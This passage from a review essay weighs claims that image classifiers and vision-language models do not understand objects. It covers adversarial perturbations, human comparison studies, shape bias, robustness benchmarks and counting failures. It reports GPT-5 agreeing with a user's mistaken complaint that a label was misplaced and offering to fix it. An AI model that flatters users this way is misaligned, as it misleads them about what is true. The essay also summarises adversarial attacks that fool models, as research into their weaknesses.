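Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. The fixed-rule result is more surprising despite its lower accuracy, because a network that learned from the visible animals in that set would have learned to label dogs "cat" and got nearly every test picture wrong. The perturbations were the main thing connecting the training pictures to the right answers, and they were enough to teach the network to recognise many real photographs.

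Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, making training pictures that kept mainly the features used by a network made resistant to attack. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was much harder to fool, so the weakness comes at least partly from the data. The theory also explains why a perturbation made for one network often fools another, since both have learned the same faint patterns from similar photographs.

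This counts against the word "coincidental", because the faint patterns in photographs, unlike the flukes in Smith's random spending data, still worked on test pictures that the new network had never seen. Smith's wider conclusion is less affected. Sorting cats from dogs by faint patterns does not require knowing that dogs bark, and Ilyas and colleagues themselves remark that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier" than any other equally predictive feature, a point Smith could make as a criticism.

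The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test the result. The editors report in Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran both began as sceptics and reproduced the main experiment. Each also found a limit to the result. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that some perturbations carry faint traces of robust features, which could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-label version, but he found no such effect in the fixed-rule version. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fool a network but reflect nothing in the data, so some failures are plain defects.

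In a third reply, Eric Wallace trained networks on another network's mistakes, or on its labels for unrelated pictures, and they also did well on real test photographs. This suggests that a trained network's wrong answers can transfer much of what it has learned, even when no one has perturbed the pictures. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that perhaps only certain network designs can learn useful non-robust features, which leaves room for Marcus's and Mitchell's view. The cause is still disputed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the failures to superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has neurons.

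Even a pattern that predicts well may not belong to the object. The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, says the debate has focused on whether such patterns are signal or noise and has neglected artifacts. A lens flare in a photograph is an artifact that reliably shows where the light was, though nothing in the scene looks like it. The faint patterns might be artifacts too, or they might be real features that people happen not to perceive, like the colours that birds with an extra type of colour receptor can see in each other's plumage. Buckner suggests asking what happens when someone changes the pattern. A certain German forest reliably gave him a visual migraine on sunny days, so the migraine predicted the forest perfectly, but treating the migraine would not have changed the forest.

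That test is close to Smith's distinction between correlation and causation. But Buckner's birds are a problem for Smith's advice that a knowledgeable person should judge whether a pattern makes sense. If people can't see some real patterns, that person will reject them along with the spurious ones.

### Unfair comparisons

Psychologists have long had to interpret strange failures in infants and animals. A baby who drops a toy does not seem to expect it to fall, but the baby may just have poor control of its hands. When researchers instead show infants an object that appears to float, the infants stare longer, as if surprised. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses this case to separate competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it shows on a particular test. He asks researchers to draw the same distinction for machines.

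An image classifier has an obvious handicap of this kind because its list of labels has no "none of these". AlexNet could not report that a picture looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one. Its confidence also doesn't measure how bus-like a picture is in absolute terms, because the softmax formula depends only on the differences between scores. If 999 labels all score 0, "school bus" reaches 99 per cent confidence with a score of about 11.5. If the others all score −100, it reaches the same confidence with a score of −88.5. "School bus, 99 per cent" therefore means only that the label scored well above the others.

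Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested people who, like the network, had to choose from a fixed set of labels. They used 48 of the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved. In one version, each image came with two labels, AlexNet's choice and one drawn at random from the other 47 images, and participants had to guess which was the machine's. They were right 74 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance. In another version, the researchers did not mention a machine and asked "What is this?", with all 48 labels on the screen. About 90 per cent of participants agreed with AlexNet more often than chance would predict.

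That last figure counts the people who matched AlexNet more often than chance, which took only two matches in 48 images. It doesn't show near-total agreement. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found that the average participant had matched AlexNet on about 10 per cent of the images, compared with the 2 per cent expected from guessing. Of the 335 people in the two versions with 48 labels, none matched it on half the images or more.

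Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own test with ten of the images and four labels for each. When the three wrong labels were random, people agreed with the network 49.8 per cent of the time. When the wrong labels also suited the picture's colours and shapes, agreement fell to 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. For example, an orange curve on a dark background might as easily be a table lamp as a volcano. The network chose "volcano" with over 99 per cent confidence, although "table lamp" was also one of its possible labels. People can see the resemblance the network responds to, but they find it far from decisive.

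Zhou and Firestone offer a distinction that helps explain this. A cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, and a classifier has no way to express the difference. This is a fair defence of the classifier's answer, but Smith still has a point, because nothing in the training required the network to learn the difference between resembling a bus and being one. That difference is a large part of what he means by knowing what a bus is. The forced choice also doesn't excuse the errors on the ostrich pictures or the man in the printed glasses, because the correct labels were on the list.

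With perturbed photographs, humans may have the relevant handicap. Firestone points out that some perturbations are too small to change a single pixel on an ordinary display, and that the eye loses many others. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, each fitted with a layer that blurs pictures roughly as the retina does. They flashed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each and asked, for instance, "cat or dog?" As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its strength but spoils its fit with the picture. People made more mistakes with the real perturbations than with the upside-down ones. When neither answer was right, as with an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", they chose the perturbation's target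 more often than chance would predict.

Veerabadran and colleagues, a group that shares several members with Elsayed and colleagues, put the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points, an effect of about two thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.66). The two reports have exactly the same participant numbers, so they probably describe one experiment and should not count as separate confirmations. The perturbations were large enough to see, at up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, and people with unlimited time generally recognised the pictures correctly.

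The newer experiments of Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller perturbations. In one, nearly 400 people saw two copies of the same photograph, each perturbed towards a different wrong label. They were asked, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. With changes of at most two brightness steps, people chose the copy that the perturbation favoured 52 per cent of the time (d = 0.18), where chance was 50 per cent. A network that had played no part in making the perturbations chose it 85.3 per cent of the time, about eighteen times as far above chance.

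People who know what cats are can therefore be swayed, very slightly, by the same patterns. Some sensitivity to the patterns is compatible with understanding, though classifying images mainly by them may not be. Handicaps in the test cannot easily explain so large a gap between people and networks. Dujmović and colleagues add that other attacks change an object's colour or pose in ways anyone can see, so poor eyesight is not the main reason people resist them.

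Firestone accepts that some differences between people and networks are deep. He cites a study in which nine networks failed to learn to tell whether two abstract shapes were the same or different, a task that people find trivial and that offers only two labels. The researchers attributed the failure to a fundamental limitation of feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, report that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks.

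### Where the positions part

One disagreement is over whether a system that understands objects must make human-like errors. Smith comes close to assuming that it must, since he treats mistakes people would not make as signs that the concept is missing. But a colour-blind gardener who picks unripe tomatoes still knows what a tomato is. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability, and the people in the flashed-picture experiment made mistakes even with unaltered photographs. A network that made only human-like errors could also lack understanding, because, as Firestone says, whether machines process images as people do is a separate question from whether they are truly intelligent.

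The positions also differ on whether understanding comes in degrees. Feser holds that it does not, because a slide rule with more scales still understands nothing. Smith's account suggests that it does. Someone can know a wagon's parts without knowing its uses, and a network that reliably detected wheels would have a small part of what he counts as understanding. Fooling a classifier might then show that its understanding is patchy, but could not show that it has none.

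Smith has two arguments, and which one he relies on determines whether any test result could count against him. In practice he treats tests as evidence. In the 2024 essay he asked three chatbots for the minimum number of weighings needed to find the heavier of two coins. Two described procedures with a needless second weighing, and the third put both coins on the same side of the scale. Smith took these answers as a sign that the programs do not know what words mean. If wrong answers are evidence for that conclusion, correct answers to similar puzzles should be at least weak evidence against it. He could reasonably object that a puzzle might have been in a program's training data, but using new puzzles would answer that objection.

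His wagon essay suggests a similar test for pictures. A program would see an unfamiliar wagon with two of its wheels hidden and have to say what is on the far side, what the wagon is for, and what would happen if a child sat in it at the top of a hill. An image classifier cannot take this test, but a vision-language model can, because it accepts both pictures and text and answers in text. Smith could accept good answers as evidence of some understanding, or he could say that a program trained on patterns can only imitate it. The second reply would commit him to Feser's view that programs will "never" understand, and the mislabelled pictures would no longer matter to his case.

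## How newer models handle altered and unusual images

### Sketches and outlines

Clinicians use line drawings to test whether patients with brain damage can still recognise objects, and these tests are the closest published match to Smith's drawing of a wagon. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports how three vision-language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did on 51 visual tests between August and November 2024. The models matched or beat healthy adults on straightforward recognition, such as outlines and silhouettes, so the failure Smith reported had largely disappeared for clean outlines by 2024.

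The same models did badly on tests that people find easier. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored more than two standard deviations below the human average on 18 tests, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on 16. In a patient, a gap of that size would count as a clinical impairment. The models had trouble comparing the lengths of lines, and all three scored below chance at matching partly hidden shapes. The shape-matching result is evidence against the view that Smith's wagon essay is out of date, because Smith predicts errors there when something partly hides the wagon.

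Newer models do much better on comparable tasks. *AdaLoop* (2026) gives October 2026 scores on 24 basic visual tasks, including matching overlapping shapes, completing jigsaws and working out how a folded sheet will look. GPT-6 Astra got 92.6 per cent right, Gemini 4 Argon 87.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 71.3. On a second set of pictures, made to differ from the first, their scores fell to 80.6, 73.0 and 48.7 per cent. Because these tasks differ from the clinical tests, the scores don't directly measure how far the gap with people has closed.

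Hand-drawn sketches may be harder for models than clean outlines. In *O3SLM*, Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025) report that large vision-language models struggle with sketches, and attribute this to the lack of a large dataset combining sketches, photographs and written instructions. If so, the models have had too little training on sketches, which is a less serious problem than the one Smith diagnoses.

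Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues (2026), in *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs*, looked at something closer to Smith's definition of understanding, the parts of an object. They gave nine models a sketch, the object's name and a shuffled list of its parts, and asked for the order in which someone had drawn them. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.88 for agreement with people on the order of pairs of parts, where 1 is perfect, and GPT-5 nano scored 0.81. But when the team blanked the sketch, withheld it or swapped in a different one, they found that the ordering came from the language model, so the models didn't need to look at the drawing. In a pilot experiment, a model also became worse at locating parts as the drawings became sparser. These models have plenty of information about the parts of a coffee cup but connect it only loosely to the lines on the page.

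### Shape and texture

Standard networks still tend to label the cat with elephant skin an elephant, as *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) confirms. Retraining on repainted pictures can change this, and so can other training methods. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), ordinary image networks relied mostly on texture, while networks guided by language during training shifted markedly towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar shift after training modelled on how human vision develops.

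The usual measure of all this is weaker than it looks. Researchers calculate it as

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

and leave out every other answer. Suppose a network names the shape in 80 pictures out of 1,000, the texture in 20, and something else entirely in the remaining 900. Its shape bias is 80 per cent, although it recognised the shape in only 8 per cent of the pictures.

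The test pictures are also flawed. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that repainting an object in another object's texture can carry over some of the second object's outlines, so a network that answers "elephant" to a picture with elephant texture might be responding partly to shape. *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing the conflicting texture from the background raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as retraining on repainted pictures did. The retrained network in the original study may therefore have learned partly to ignore the background, so its score of 81 per cent is poor evidence that it learned to see shapes as people do.

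Smith can still say that many classifiers rely heavily on surface patterns, but these results concern image networks, so they don't establish how a current vision-language model would interpret the cat.

### Small perturbations

Researchers who try to protect classifiers from perturbations mostly rely on adversarial training, which trains the network on altered pictures. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests the resulting classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's 186 defended classifiers with undefended ones. The table gives the most attack-resistant classifier for each collection of pictures. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

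| Pictures | Largest change to any value, out of 255 steps | Defended, unaltered pictures | Defended, under attack | Best undefended, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |

All three defended classifiers date from 2024, as do the newest entries on the leaderboard. The best ImageNet classifier now withstands most attacks of this size, which is real progress since the ostrich pictures, but an attacker can still make it mislabel about a fifth of the photographs it would otherwise get right. Its error rate on ordinary photographs is also about 12 percentage points higher than that of the best undefended classifier. Some of that gap comes from differences in design, since defended ImageNet classifiers trail undefended ones of the same design by only 8.5 points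 on average.

A classifier that resists attack might still sort pictures very differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this with four defended classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026). They used an image generator to search for pictures on which two classifiers disagreed with high confidence, with one returning "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people then judged 1,008 of these pictures by choosing between the two labels. A person's choice matched the majority view of the other participants about 86 per cent of the time. The four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

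That last result is not as bad as it sounds, because the average for the four classifiers was bound to be 50 per cent. The two in each pair always gave opposite answers, so a person who agreed with one had to disagree with the other. The figures do show that none of the four agreed with people noticeably more often than the rest. A fairer comparison uses 17 other defended classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

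These failures have become rarer, so Smith has less evidence for his argument, but the training that reduced them has not taught models to categorize images as people do. Vision-language models can also be fooled. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5-series, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 models describing an altered picture of a panda as a dog, though these are selected examples and don't give an error rate.

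### Animals with too many legs

Anh Nguyen, who had helped to evolve the striped school bus, later worked on *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), which uses almost the opposite design. It tests models on pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as a puma with five legs. The researchers asked five vision-language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether each picture showed an animal with four legs. Every model was right every time on the original pictures, but their average accuracy on the altered ones was 25.11 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on the related task of counting.

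Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in later models in a larger test, *CounterCount*. They made 554 pairs of pictures, each with one normal picture and one showing the wrong number of some part, such as a car with six wheels. They asked 16 models to choose the right number from four options.

| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
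| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

Gemma-4-31B scored highest of the models on the altered pictures, at 64.6 per cent. Each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, which makes individuals look slightly more accurate than they are, but that can't explain a gap of 48 points. The models were also tested with step-by-step reasoning switched off, though switching it on in four open models added only 3.8 points on average. The 16 models did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the scores describe the weaker models of 2026 and may not hold for the strongest.

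Of the models' wrong answers on altered pictures, 77 per cent were the normal number for that object. Poor counting would have scattered the errors more widely. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models were getting the usual number by recognising the object in the picture, without help from its name. Telling them that some pictures had unrealistic counts raised the average only to 53.8 per cent.

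This is a new failure, and it doesn't fit Smith's wagon essay, in which only the children expect wheels on the hidden side. These models have something that works like an expectation, and it can override the picture. They gave the normal number of parts most often when the researchers had removed a part, 64 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with 22 to 36 per cent when the researchers had added parts.

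That complicates any test based on hidden wheels. A model that always answers "four" will be right about a wagon with two wheels out of sight and wrong about a wagon that has lost one. To get both right, it must distinguish a hidden wheel from a missing one. Smith could fairly compare this failure to the school bus example, since in both cases a familiar cue produces the usual answer whether or not the rest of the picture fits.

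### The possum and the posse

Smith's own recent tests concern drawing. In August 2025, soon after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that talking to GPT-5 was like talking to a PhD-level expert, Smith gave it three prompts. One asked for a picture of a possum with five labelled body parts. As he reports in Mind Matters' *What Kind of a “PhD-level Expert” Is ChatGPT 5.0?*, the possum looked reasonable but four of the five labels were wrong. The ear and eye labels were close, but the nose label pointed to a leg and the tail label to a foot. Smith says he tried only those three prompts and published all the answers.

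In September Smith tried to repeat the test, but a typing error and autocorrect turned "possum" into "posse". GPT-5 drew a group of cowboys, with the ear and shoulder labels pointing to hats and a label reading "fand" pointing to a knee. Mind Matters' *GPT 5.0 Doesn't Understand But Is Eager to Please* describes Smith complaining about mistakes that GPT-5 had not made. The foot label was correctly on a foot, for instance, but when he asked why it was pointing at a shoulder, GPT-5 agreed with him and offered to fix it. After several redrawings, only the ear label had improved. Smith concluded that language models do not know what words mean or how they relate to the real world, and so cannot tell whether their output is true.

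Mark Liberman of the linguistics blog Language Log got similar results when he asked GPT-5 for images of a cat with four parts labelled and a human hand with the thumb, palm, wrist and pointer finger labelled. The blog's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025) describes the results as "good-quality images with absurdly-weird labelling".

These tests bear only indirectly on Smith's claim about recognition. The possum prompt asks the program to turn words into a picture, the reverse of a classifier's task, and to place each label by the right part of the animal it draws. A program could fail at that and still find the tail in a photograph. Liberman tried one uploaded picture and thought GPT-5 labelled it acceptably, though a reader objected that it had marked an empty spot as a hand. Another reader noticed that the words around the possum were in roughly the right places but the connecting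 lines led to the wrong ones.

Difficulty with drawing doesn't explain all of GPT-5's errors. Liberman said he would expect a student to produce a very bad drawing with correct labels, the reverse of what GPT-5 did. The argument about the posse is more relevant than the drawings because GPT-5 was answering questions about an existing picture. But Smith's questions were leading, so its answers could equally reflect a readiness to agree with the user or an inability to see the foot. He could have distinguished between these explanations by asking what the foot label was pointing at.

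In Mind Matters' *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Inherently Frail and Unreliable* (2026), Smith reports repeating his possum test on Google's Gemini 3, which he asked to draw a possum with five labeled parts. The first drawing had five correct labels, and the next day's had six, all correct. He suspected that Google had trained the model on his example. He then asked for six labeled parts and got labels such as "fileiinspie". Drawings of a kangaroo and a rabbit also had wrong labels, as did two more possums drawn from the original prompt. In all, two of his eight drawings had correct labels.

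The late failures led Smith to revise part of his conclusion. He still holds that language models don't know how words relate to the world, but he now adds that their answers vary at random, which makes any single test hard to interpret. That applies to the successes as well, though luck alone is unlikely to explain them, because attaching five labels to five parts at random would get them all right only one time in 120.

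A larger test of drawing shows rapid improvement. *GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave image generators 1,000 exam-style drawing tasks in ten subjects. A drawing counted as correct only if the content, spelling and placement of labels all passed. In biology, GPT-Image-1, OpenAI's image model at the time of the possum test, got 22.8 per cent of drawings right. Its successor, GPT-Image-1.5, got 56.4 per cent, and Google's Nano Banana Pro got 75.6 per cent. Special training on a possum cannot explain a rise across so many different tasks.

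Smith wrote in Mind Matters' *The Core Problem with Large Language Models* (2026) that he meant his examples as evidence that such models are inherently unreliable, not as "gotchas." Nano Banana Pro still got about one in four biology drawings wrong, too many for a textbook publisher to print its diagrams unchecked. But a program that did not connect the word "tail" with what a tail looks like would not get the rest right.
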